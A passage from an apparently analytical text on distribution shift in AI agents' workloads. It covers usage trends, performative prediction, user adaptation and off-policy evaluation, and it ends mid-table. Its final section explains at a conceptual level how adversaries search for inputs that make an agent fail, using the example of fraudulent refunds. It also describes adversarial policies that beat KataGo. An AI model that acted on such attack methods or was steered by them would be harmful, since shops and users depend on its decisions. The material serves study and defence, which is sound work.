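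Requests also vary with the time of day. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. People most often asked for the news at 7 a.m. and for advice on sleep at about 5 a.m. At weekends, people used Claude Code less for the internal parts of web services and more for games, trading programs and AI agents. Like the online shop's Monday refund requests, most of these changes are large but predictable.

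A seven-day sample includes every day of the week, so the weekly cycle doesn't distort comparisons between samples, but it covers only one week of the year. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. A sample from that week would have greatly overstated how common tax requests were that spring. The fall in coursework between November and February could also be seasonal, and two samples aren't enough to tell a seasonal change from a trend. The closest available match by season is January 2025 and February 2026, when the ten most common tasks made up 21% and 19% of Claude.ai conversations, a smaller difference than between November and February.

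The June figures are hard to compare with the older series because the method changed. They combine chat with Cowork, a product for longer tasks, which could account for the apparent fall in personal use from 42% in February to about 39% in June. The 39% is an average of the weekday and weekend figures that assumes equal traffic every day.

Anthropic's dashboard for the index lists its latest update as 26 June 2026. A separate Anthropic study from November 2026 covers only researchers. Data analysis made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The mix again differs between products, here within a single profession, but these figures don't show how it changes over time.

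### New users or changed habits

The mix of problems on a service is an average over its users, weighted by how much each one uses it. It can change because people change their habits or because different people start using the service. Hicke and Tomlinson point out in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) that earlier studies of usage over time mostly show trends for all users together or differences between groups. One of their examples is Chatterji and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

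To separate the two causes, Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They chose about 250 users for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more. For the overall trend, they randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort every conversation into one of nine purposes.

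The overall mix changed a lot between the first ten days and the last ten:

| Purpose | Early April | Late September |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Getting to a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Looking up facts and getting to websites lost 16.8 points between them, so the total variation distance is at least 0.17.

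Individual users changed much less. People active on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in any purpose. People active on more than 25 days asked for text more often and for websites less often, but these changes were usually much smaller than the overall ones. Users also brought slightly less variety, with the number of different purposes and subjects falling by 10% to 30% over their time on the service. Across the measures where individuals changed, such as the complexity of their messages, the overall trend was about three times as large as the individual change, and the difference between light and heavy users was about ten times as large. That difference was present from their first conversations.

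Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that the overall mix changed mainly because users who started later behaved differently. Their sampling could have produced part of the trend. To find new users, they removed everyone who had used Copilot between January and March, so the sample for 1 April contained only people who had just appeared. By September it also contained regular users, who tend to bring more complex tasks. But sampling is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Hicke and Tomlinson also looked at people active on only one to four days, who hardly had time to become regular users. Within this group, those who started later showed the same trends as the service as a whole.

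This is fairly good news for someone who deploys an agent to a fixed group of people, because the group's past requests may predict its future ones better than the trend for a whole service would suggest. The evidence is limited, though, because the averages could hide users who changed in opposite directions, and Copilot in 2024 was mostly a tool for looking things up, whereas current agents carry out long tasks.

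### Templates in a large chat dataset

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI and others have used for forecasts. They found that much of it consists of programs sending the same instructions repeatedly. They called a conversation templated if its first 500 characters were identical to those of at least 99 others, and found that 774 templates account for 39% of the dataset.

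The largest template, with about 200,000 conversations, has the model play a character in a game's group chat. The second largest, with about 146,000, has it write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Nine of the ten largest appear in intense spikes after September 2024.

Templates distort raw counts in two ways, the first of which is dilution. If a class makes up 10% of ordinary conversations and never appears in templates, its share falls to 6.1% once templates fill 39% of the log. An analyst might conclude that people had lost interest in the class, even though as many were asking about it as before.

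The second is a loss of precision, because one programmer's decision can determine the class of 200,000 conversations. The published counts imply a total of about 3.2 million conversations. Suppose each template belongs entirely to one class and we treat it as a single draw with a very large weight, while all conversations outside the templates are independent. The dataset then estimates a class's share only about as precisely as 150 independent conversations would. Nearly all of the loss comes from the two largest templates.

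Whether to remove templates depends on the purpose of the count. Someone planning how many computers to buy should keep them, because the system has to answer every request, but a study of what people need could count each template once. Hicke and Tomlinson instead excluded all data from September 2024 onwards from their main results, and report that removing the remaining templated conversations does not significantly change the trends.

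WildChat's trends are larger than Copilot's and sometimes go in the opposite direction. From March 2023 to August 2024, text generation grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of WildChat conversations, so the distance between the early and late mixes is at least 0.33. Gathering information for a task fell from 22.7% to 11.3% on WildChat but rose on Copilot, so predicting Copilot's trend from WildChat's would have given the wrong direction.

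WildChat's users also differ from the typical Copilot user. Even its occasional users do a lot of programming and fiction writing, and its overall mix of uses is closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users. By contrast, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public chat datasets as skewed toward casual use. These descriptions can both be right, since Claude's users probably do more professional work than Copilot's did, and a public dataset therefore can't be typical of both services.

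### Models trained on older prompts

Usage shares show that the mix of problems changes, but not how much the change hurts a model's performance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tests this with a method called LENS, which compares models trained on different parts of WildChat. It reports that shifts in users' prompts are associated with a "73% average loss". This figure is easy to misread, and only a third of the settings behind it involve time.

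They started with 479,000 English prompts that people had sent between April 2023 and May 2024, each with the answer from an OpenAI model. They then created 192 settings, each of which pairs a set of training prompts with a set of test prompts from a different source:

- In 64 settings, the test prompts come from a later period. Seegmiller and Preum sorted the data by date and cut it into 12 equal parts, which they call months.
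- In 56 settings, the test prompts come from a different group of users. They formed eight groups according to how early people started and how many prompts they sent per day.
- In 72 settings, the test prompts come from a different place. They used nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

The settings share 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three open models on each set, producing 81 models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, here on 5,000 to 10,000 prompts and answers. The open models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, which have roughly 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

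For each setting, they compared the resulting model with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the model without the matching data lost. It doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were, so a model could have a loss rate of 73% even if those answers were only slightly worse.

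They also measured how similar the training and test prompts were, using a score called MAUVE. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, groups similar prompts into clusters, and compares how common each cluster is in the two sets. A score near 1 means that the sets are almost indistinguishable, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The averages were:

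| Difference between training and test prompts | Similarity | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The 73% is the average of the three loss rates. For time alone, the model with older data lost about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, where 50% would mean no disadvantage. The disadvantage tended to grow with the time gap. In one example, a model trained on the first four months lost 53% and won 30% of its comparisons on prompts from four months later.

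These results don't show that time matters much less than who the users are, because the oracles differ. For a user group or a place, the oracle is trained only on data from the same source as the test. For a month, it is trained on data from that month and all earlier ones. When the test month is the eighth, only about an eighth of the oracle's training prompts come from that month, and in the example above about half come from the same four months as the other model's. This makes the two models much more alike and the result closer to a draw. A model trained only on the latest month might have won by more.

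By the similarity score, prompts from different user groups are more alike than prompts from different months, yet across user groups the model without the matching data almost never won. Templated prompts may partly explain this. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but prompts that filled the same template with different words would remain, so an oracle could have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. They did find repetitive, templated prompts among the heaviest users.

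Templates could also exaggerate the change over time. Seegmiller and Preum read pairs of prompts by hand and concluded that later prompts were longer and had more detailed instructions. Their main example of a later prompt is the Midjourney template that Hicke and Tomlinson found about 146,000 times. Some of the fall in similarity from 0.96 to 0.54 may therefore come from the arrival of one popular template rather than a general change in how people write.

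Another problem is that WildChat's answers come from several OpenAI models. If later answers came from better models, the oracle learned from better answers as well as more recent prompts, so it would have had an advantage even without drift.

The study gives good evidence that WildChat prompts change measurably within a year, and weaker evidence that small models benefit from recent examples. It doesn't show how much performance a frontier model loses as prompts change. Frontier models are far larger and train on far more varied data, so a few thousand recent prompts would probably matter less to them. Measuring their loss would require one fixed model's success rate on comparable tasks from successive months, which a comparison of two fine-tuned models can't provide.

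### Agents in simulations that change

Most prompts in these datasets need only a single answer, but conditions can change while an agent is still working. Two recent studies simulated such changes. Because the experimenters designed the changes, the results can show how agents cope with them but not how often they happen in deployment.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million, and the simulation ends if the cash runs out. Each month the agent can look up information and then take one action: update the accounts, try to raise money, or do nothing. Economic conditions follow a fixed path from real historical data, with dates removed so that the agent can't recognise a famous crisis. They start out good, turn bad, and eventually recover.

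Eleven models took part, in most cases with five runs each:

| Model | Runs that survived |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama-3-8B | 20% each |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Mixtral-8x7B | 0% |

The eleven models average 19%. Han and colleagues report 16%, which excludes Gemini. Two finance professionals also played the simulation, and both survived.

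Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when conditions turned from good to bad. The professionals had built a large cash reserve during the first 20 months, and Qwen3.5-9B had built a smaller one. Llama-3.3-70B never raised any money. Its company's cash still grew to an average peak of about $39 million, then ran out. Doing almost nothing evidently worked while conditions were good, but the model had no reserve when they changed.

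That is consistent with the change causing the failures, but it doesn't prove it. Han and colleagues didn't run a version with constant conditions, and some agents failed in ways that have little to do with change. GPT-5.4 explored at the start and then did nothing in 99% of months. Qwen3.5-397B kept making forecasts but never updated the accounts. All runs also faced the same downturn at the same time, so the cluster of failures reflects a single sequence of events. The small Qwen model beat the much larger one, but with five runs each, the result would need repeating before anyone concludes that size doesn't help.

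In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), an agent moves around a grid, collects three keys and leaves through a door. It sees only nearby squares, and some of what it sees is wrong. Every 25 steps the "weather" can change, which affects how reliable moves are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps the agent jumps to a fixed square. After 100 steps its abilities get worse, so moves may fail more often and looking around uses more energy.

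With all of these switched on, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran 50 games for each model at each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the grid size. Qwen3-235B won one game out of 150. The best model also varied with grid size.

The loss of ability probably had little effect on the wins. The four stronger models' winning games averaged between 23 and 85 steps, so most must have ended before step 100.

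Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then tested difficulties one at a time, with the others switched off, to measure the effect of each. Two of these tests involve a change during the game. Agents generally won less often when hazards spread faster from square to square. More frequent jumps had no consistent effect. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps freed it when it was stuck, but did worse at some longer intervals. Each win rate comes from only five games, though. If the true win rate is 50%, five games give a standard error of 22 percentage points, so many of the differences could be chance. The published single-difficulty tests also leave out the weather and the loss of ability, the two changes most like a company updating an agent's tools.

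Both studies used models from early 2026 or before, so their success rates are a poor guide to newer agents.

### How fast the mix moves

The usage data are more informative about the claim that the mix is constant. These are the changes in terms of total variation distance:

| Service and classes | Period | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai: computing and mathematics, everything else | November 2025 to February 2026 | 0.01 |
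| Claude.ai: work, personal use, coursework | November 2025 to February 2026 | 0.07 |
| Claude chat and Cowork: personal use, everything else | Weekday to weekend | Almost 0.15 |
| Bing Copilot: nine purposes | April to September 2024 | At least 0.17 |
| WildChat: nine purposes | March 2023 to August 2024 | At least 0.33 |

The mix of broad problem classes changes over time, but treating it as constant is often a reasonable approximation for a few weeks. Excluding the weekly cycle and the steady coding share, the mixes moved by about 0.02 to 0.03 per month. The true rates could be higher, because the Copilot and WildChat figures are lower limits and a mix that moves away and back shows no net change.

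These rates give a rough estimate of how much of the log to count. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 problems a day in 20 classes, and its mix drifts steadily by 0.03 per month, or one millionth per problem. The earlier formula then gives a best window of about 17,000 problems, or 17 days, with an error bound of about 0.05. In practice, counting two or three whole weeks would make sense, so that every day of the week gets equal weight.

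Narrow classes are much less steady. Some API uses doubled their shares in three months, and tax requests fell to an eighth of their peak within weeks. These changes hardly affect the broad mix if the classes are small, but they matter a lot to someone who maintains a tool for one of them. Changes across narrow classes are also harder to measure. Claude.ai conversations cover more than 3,000 O*NET tasks, and with that many classes, two samples of a million independent conversations could differ by up to about 0.04 on average even if nothing had changed. The broad mix moves by that much in a month or two.

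A longer period doesn't always bring a larger change in the mix of problems. Claude's mix differs more between a Friday and a Saturday than its purposes did between November and February. Over hours and days, most of the change follows predictable cycles. Over months, new users arriving and work moving between products seem to matter more, and neither follows a regular schedule.

All of these series pool many people, which smooths out the changes that any one of them causes. An agent with only a few customers doesn't get this smoothing. If one company supplies a fifth of its work, its mix can move by up to 0.2 on the day that company leaves, which may be more than Copilot's moved in six months.

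## When the agent's own behaviour changes the problems it receives

If an agent keeps failing at tasks from a company that supplies a fifth of its work, the company may leave, and the agent's own performance will have changed its mix of problems. Most of the earlier examples of drift had outside causes. After a bad batch of kettles, for example, refund requests would have risen whichever agent the shop was using, so the shop could estimate the new mix first and then choose the best agent for it.

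A shop can't work out what mix of messages its agent will receive before choosing the agent if the mix depends on that choice. Suppose the shop has two versions of its agent. The first settles a refund request in a minute, and the second begins with a long questionnaire. Customers with small complaints don't bother writing to the second, so refund requests make up 30% of the first version's messages but 15% of the second's.

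A distribution that depends on the deployed agent is usually written D(θ), where θ is the agent or the numbers that define it. Here D(θ) may never change, meaning that the same agent would always receive the same mix of problems. But the first agent's log covers only the mix that agent received, so a longer log doesn't help the shop predict what the second would receive.

### How success can change the mix

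Suppose an agent's problems start out evenly divided between two classes, and it succeeds on 95% of the first and 60% of the second. People return with the kinds of problem it solved, so each class's next share is proportional to its current share times its success rate. After one round, the first class has a share of

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 61%

Repeating the calculation gives:

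| Round | Share of first class | Average success | Failures on second class per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 77.5% | 200 |
| 1 | 61% | 81.5% | 155 |
| 2 | 71% | 85.0% | 114 |
| 3 | 80% | 88.0% | 80 |

Average success rises by more than 10 points although the agent hasn't improved at anything. Failures on the second class become rarer in the log because people have stopped bringing those problems. A developer who fixes the most frequent failures first would give the second class less and less attention, and retraining on the log would specialise the agent further. If the success rates were reversed, the mix would move just as far in the opposite direction, and the log would again make the agent look like the right choice.

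*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap between an app's existing users and all its potential users. In the worst case it considers, the predictions match the data from existing users but are wrong for the wider population. In the example, the success rate in the third-round log is 88%, but it would be 77.5% for a new group of users with the original needs.

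The rule for returning users is only an assumption, and feedback can also have the opposite effect. If people resubmit every failed problem once, the log contains 1.05 requests per problem in the first class and 1.4 per problem in the second. The second class then makes up 57% of requests, so the problems the agent fails more often look more common than they are.

### Stable and optimal agents

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such feedback. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

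They judge a model by its performative risk, its average loss on the data that result from deploying it:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ)

Here Z is a data point and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, whereas ordinary training changes only the predictions. This leads to two different ideas of a good model:

- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models.
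- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data gives the same model again.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a video site. Suppose viewers would finish 70% of comedies and 30% of news reports if the site had no influence. A model predicts completion rates of 50% + θ for comedies and 50% − θ for news. The site promotes the videos it expects people to finish, which raises the true rate for comedies to 70% + 0.2θ and lowers the rate for news to 30% − 0.2θ.

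Training a model before the site has any influence gives θ = 20 points. Deploying that model raises the completion rate for comedies to 74%, so repeated retraining gives θ = 24, then 24.8, and eventually 25. The model with θ = 25 is stable because it predicts that viewers will finish 75% of comedies, and they do.

The optimal model has θ = 33.3 points. It predicts that viewers will finish 83% of comedies, but they finish only 77%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining the model on the data it produces would undo this advantage, since the best prediction for that data is 77%. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error here, and viewers may not be better off.

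In general, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, neither property implies the other.

### When repeated retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Their condition involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits the model's influence. Changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd, measured by the Wasserstein distance.
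- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. A larger γ means that the best parameters move less when the data change.

If two models differ by d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. This changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, which moves the best parameters by at most βεd/γ. When ε is below γ/β, retraining therefore brings the two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to that model by a factor of about a thousand. By a similar argument, stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how quickly the loss changes with the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that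 stable models can be far from optimal when the model influences the data more strongly.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of predicting how long people watch a video. Suppose the video's quality accounts for 10 minutes, and prominent placement adds half of the predicted time. Starting from a prediction of zero, repeated retraining gives predictions of 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20 minutes. With squared error, γ equals β, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1, and here it is 0.5. If placement added 1.5 times the predicted time, the predictions would be 10, 25, 47.5 and so on, growing without limit.

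Retraining can also make predictions alternate without ever settling. Suppose a traffic app predicts the chance of a jam on a bridge. If the prediction is below 50%, everyone takes the bridge and it jams. Otherwise, everyone avoids it and it stays clear. If the app retrains on the latest outcome, its prediction alternates between 100% and 0% and is wrong every time. No stable prediction exists, because a tiny change around 50% reverses the outcome, so no finite ε can bound the effect of the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues give the same example in abstract form.

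A penalty on large predictions can restore convergence. In Hardt's model, giving the penalty the same weight as the squared error halves each new prediction. With the feedback of 1.5, the predictions then approach 20 minutes, which is half the 40 minutes people actually watch. If the feedback is equally strong for every video, all predictions are wrong by the same factor and still rank the videos correctly by quality.

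### Feedback combined with outside drift

Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive models. In the convergent example, the predictions rise by 10 minutes and then by 5, so the feedback is 5/10 = 0.5. This works only if nothing else changes. If the quality component rises from 10 to 12 minutes before the second retraining, the third prediction is 17 minutes instead of 15. The measured feedback is then 0.7, and the stable prediction calculated from it is 33 minutes instead of the correct 24.

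Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of change:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that can drift but doesn't depend on the model, and α_t is its share of the data. If this share is always at least half, retraining can converge with twice the sensitivity, because the model influences at most half of the data. But when P_t drifts, the stable model moves, and retraining follows it with a delay. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss, compared with always deploying the current stable model, is at most proportional to the initial gap plus the total distance the stable model moves.

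### Why the theorem doesn't cover modern agents

Modern agents violate several of the theorem's conditions. The loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex in its parameters, and Perdomo and colleagues give a case without strong convexity in which retraining fails to converge even when the model's influence is tiny. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits agents better because users respond to what an agent does, and two networks with different parameters can behave identically.

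The theorem also requires the same agent to produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed. The two-class example does not meet this requirement, because each round's mix depends on the previous mix as well as on the agent. Real users also form habits and may not come back after a bad experience.

Even where the conditions hold, the theorem assumes that retraining finds the exact best model for the whole distribution. Perdomo and colleagues have a version for finite samples, but the number of samples it needs grows extremely fast with the number of features per data point. With 20 features, halving the permitted error takes about a million times as many samples. The developer must also know the sensitivity, ε, to check the condition. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes estimating ε from data as a key step that earlier work had mostly left aside.

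The theorem gives sufficient conditions for convergence, so retraining a modern agent may still converge when those conditions don't hold. But a developer can't rely on the theorem to guarantee it.

### Recommendations and ride matching

The best way to separate feedback from outside trends is to randomly assign users to different versions of a system, because holidays and news then affect each group equally. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses such an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost to videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. A random 10% of users got the boost between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until they had received one of these videos.

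The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. Among 200,000 sampled users, those in the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app at night during the campaign than the control group. Eight weeks later, the difference was still 3.6%. The recommender's own earlier choices therefore probably increased the number of night-time requests it received.

The mix of videos it recommended also shifted towards games and away from books and cars. The published figures for 38 categories give a total variation distance of about 0.004 between the two groups' feeds over the next eight weeks. But the campaign raised the proportion of users who saw a reminder by only 16 percentage points, from 2% to 18%. If all of the change came from these extra users, their feeds moved by about 0.025. That is similar to a month of drift in the broad chat mixes, and it resulted from one boosted video per person.

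Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the recommender, which adjusted to the interest in celebrities and related subjects that users revealed when they responded to the reminders. The users may have changed too, since in almost every category they watched a larger proportion of the videos they were shown. The experiment shows that the platform's intervention caused the changes, but it shows less clearly how much came from the algorithm and how much from new habits.

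In ride matching, the feedback is partly physical. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes how each match at the ride company Lyft moves a driver to another part of the city, which changes the possible matches for later passengers. This happens even if nobody's preferences change.

### Users who delegate different work

People can also give an agent different work as it gets better or as they learn what it can do. Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* covers developers at 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. Highly complex messages increased by 68% and simple ones by 22%. If the two kinds had been equally common at the start, complex messages would have made up 58% of their combined total by the end. Requests about documentation rose by 62%, compared with 15% for visual design.

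After better models came out, developers first sent more requests of similar difficulty, then moved to harder ones four to six weeks later. The delay is consistent with developers needing time to discover what the new models could do. But the study had no comparison group that kept the old models, so growing projects or changes in company policy could account for part of the trend.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* randomly assigned participants to an older image model, DALL-E 2, or a newer one, DALL-E 3, without telling them which. In one task, they had to reproduce a picture as closely as possible. Those with the newer model wrote prompts 24% longer on average, and their pictures were closer to the target.

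The researchers then ran the older group's prompts on the newer model. This produced 51% of the improvement, and nearly all of the rest came from the different prompts. In a second task, designing a logo, changed prompts accounted for only about 7% of the improvement. The task was fixed in both cases, so this is a within-class change caused by the model. Evaluating a new model by replaying past conversations can therefore underestimate the improvement, and in the first task it would have missed about half.

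Delegation can also determine which problems researchers measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 57 software developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also said they attempted different types of task when they had agents. METR concluded that its estimate of the time saved was probably too low, since the missing tasks were likely to be the ones where AI helped most. Random assignment couldn't correct this, because the developers chose which tasks to submit before the assignment.

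The effect of experience is less certain. Anthropic found in February 2026 that people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Comparing conversations within the same narrow task reduced the difference to about 3 points, so some of it came from which tasks people brought. Experienced users may have learned what to delegate and how to ask. But early adopters may always have been different, and people who had little success may have left, as in the two-class example. The Copilot study followed the same people over time and found that what they asked for changed much less than these comparisons between groups might suggest.

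### People who want a favourable decision

Some people deliberately change their inputs because an agent's decision matters to them. A loan applicant might close unused credit lines after learning that the bank's model counts them as a sign of risk. Researchers call the problem of making decisions under such behaviour strategic classification.

Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of their theory. Suppose an applicant has x credit lines, and each adds θ to the model's risk score. The applicant chooses a new number x′ to maximise

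−θx′ − (x′ − x)² / (2ε)

The first term is the benefit of a lower score and the second is the effort of changing. The best choice is x′ = x − εθ, so applicants change more when the model gives the feature more weight or when changing is easier. With θ = 0.5 and ε = 2, each applicant closes one credit line. In this example, that lowers their score but not their chance of default, so a bank that keeps its old cut-off will approve some people it would previously have rejected.

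When everyone makes the same adjustment, the ranking of applicants doesn't change, and the bank can correct for it by moving its cut-off. The problem is harder when some people can adjust more easily than others, because they then overtake equally risky applicants. The performatively optimal model accounts for these responses in advance. It is the bank's best first move in a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds.

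These applicants want approval, but they don't necessarily want the bank to make mistakes. A reliable borrower benefits from an accurate decision, and a risky one might qualify honestly by paying off debts. A bank can therefore reduce the problem by relying on features that are hard to fake, or that people can improve only by becoming more reliable. But someone who wants the agent to fail would look for its errors whatever features it used.

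### Evaluating a new agent from old data

Developers often want to use an old agent's records to predict how a new agent will perform. This is called off-policy evaluation, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* by Chandak and colleagues extends it to cases where an agent's past actions change the problems it later receives.

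Their simplest example is a robot that does one job a day. It earns 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but each day of running wears its motors and lowers all later earnings by, say, 1%. Running earns more on any single day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will recommend it every day. After 48 days, however, a robot that always runs has earned less in total than one that always walks.

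Suppose the old policy runs on 20% of days, and the developer wants to evaluate one that runs on 80%. Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, does this in four steps:

1. It estimates what the new policy would have earned on each past day by reweighting the records. A running day gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a walking day gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
2. It uses the weights again to estimate how earnings change from one day to the next under the new policy. Without this step, it would predict the slow wear of a robot that mostly walks.
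3. It fits a rule that predicts the next day's performance from the current day's. The daily estimates are noisy, which would make this relationship look weaker than it is, so OPEN first filters them using the estimates from earlier days.
4. It applies the rule repeatedly to forecast future performance.

In a simulation of the robot example, OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster once the robot began to run more often. Chandak and colleagues also tested it on simulations of a car whose engine wears, diabetes treatment and air ambulances. OPEN's estimates were generally less biased than those of two other methods, one that ignored change and one that allowed only for outside change. But when conditions changed quickly, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that the overall error was large.

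The method assumes that the new policy doesn't rely on actions the old one almost never took, because the records would contain little evidence about them. This is a strong assumption for a new language model, which may solve problems in ways its predecessor never tried. Long tasks are difficult even when the actions overlap. If each of ten successive choices in a record has a weight of 4, the weights multiply to about a million, and a few such records can dominate the estimate.

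Successive performances must also be correlated, and a policy's past performance must contain enough information to predict how that performance will change after any given behaviour. Most importantly, the way actions change the environment must stay fixed, even though the mix of problems can vary. Chandak and colleagues call this "higher-order stationarity". If customers become less patient with failures over time, an estimate of how they responded last year could be as outdated as last year's mix of problems.

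## Problems chosen by an adversary

An adversary is someone who picks problems in order to make the agent fail, unlike the loan applicants, who only wanted approval.

### Chance and choice

Suppose one message in 10,000 makes the online shop's agent pay a refund that it shouldn't, and the agent makes the same mistake every time it gets that message. If the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, ordinary customers cause about one wrong payment a day. Someone who draws 10,000 messages at random finds at least one that works with probability

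1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

An attacker who draws 30,000 messages at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that causes a wrong payment, and can then send that message repeatedly. Sending a thousand copies a day would raise the share of messages that cause a wrong payment from 0.01% to 9%, even though the agent has not changed.

An agent's failure rate on ordinary traffic doesn't show how often an adversary could make it fail. Suppose a shop's first agent always fails on certain messages, which make up one in 10,000 of those it ordinarily receives, while a second agent fails at random on one message in 10,000. Both have the same failure rate on ordinary traffic, but an adversary who resends a message that caused a failure will succeed every time against the first agent and about once in 10,000 tries against the second. Once the shop had some failed messages, it could replay them to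 tell the agents apart.

Drawing at random is also a slow way to search. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, so a thief who guesses at random needs about 10,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are enough. An attacker who learns something from each failed attempt can find a failure much sooner than its frequency in random draws suggests.

How often an agent was attacked in the past doesn't measure the incentive to attack it now. While a shop's agent only answers questions, a fraudster gains nothing by fooling it, so a year's log may contain no attacks. Suppose the shop then lets the agent pay refunds of up to $200. If each try costs a cent and one in 10,000 works, finding a message that works costs about $100 on average, and one $200 refund more than covers that. The old log doesn't show how many people will now try.

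Even a log of failed attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist different ones. By the rule of three, 6,000 attempts without a success imply a success rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for similar attempts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said of one such record that 6,000 failures give no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

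The clearest evidence comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move and generally plays better when it searches more positions.

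The adversary had no special powers on the board and could only place stones or pass. Wang and colleagues let it query a copy of KataGo's neural network on any position, but it couldn't see the network's internal numbers. They trained it as follows:

1. The adversary starts as a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. It learns only from its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
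3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first adversary used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

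They repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary with a completely different method. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It also beat the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
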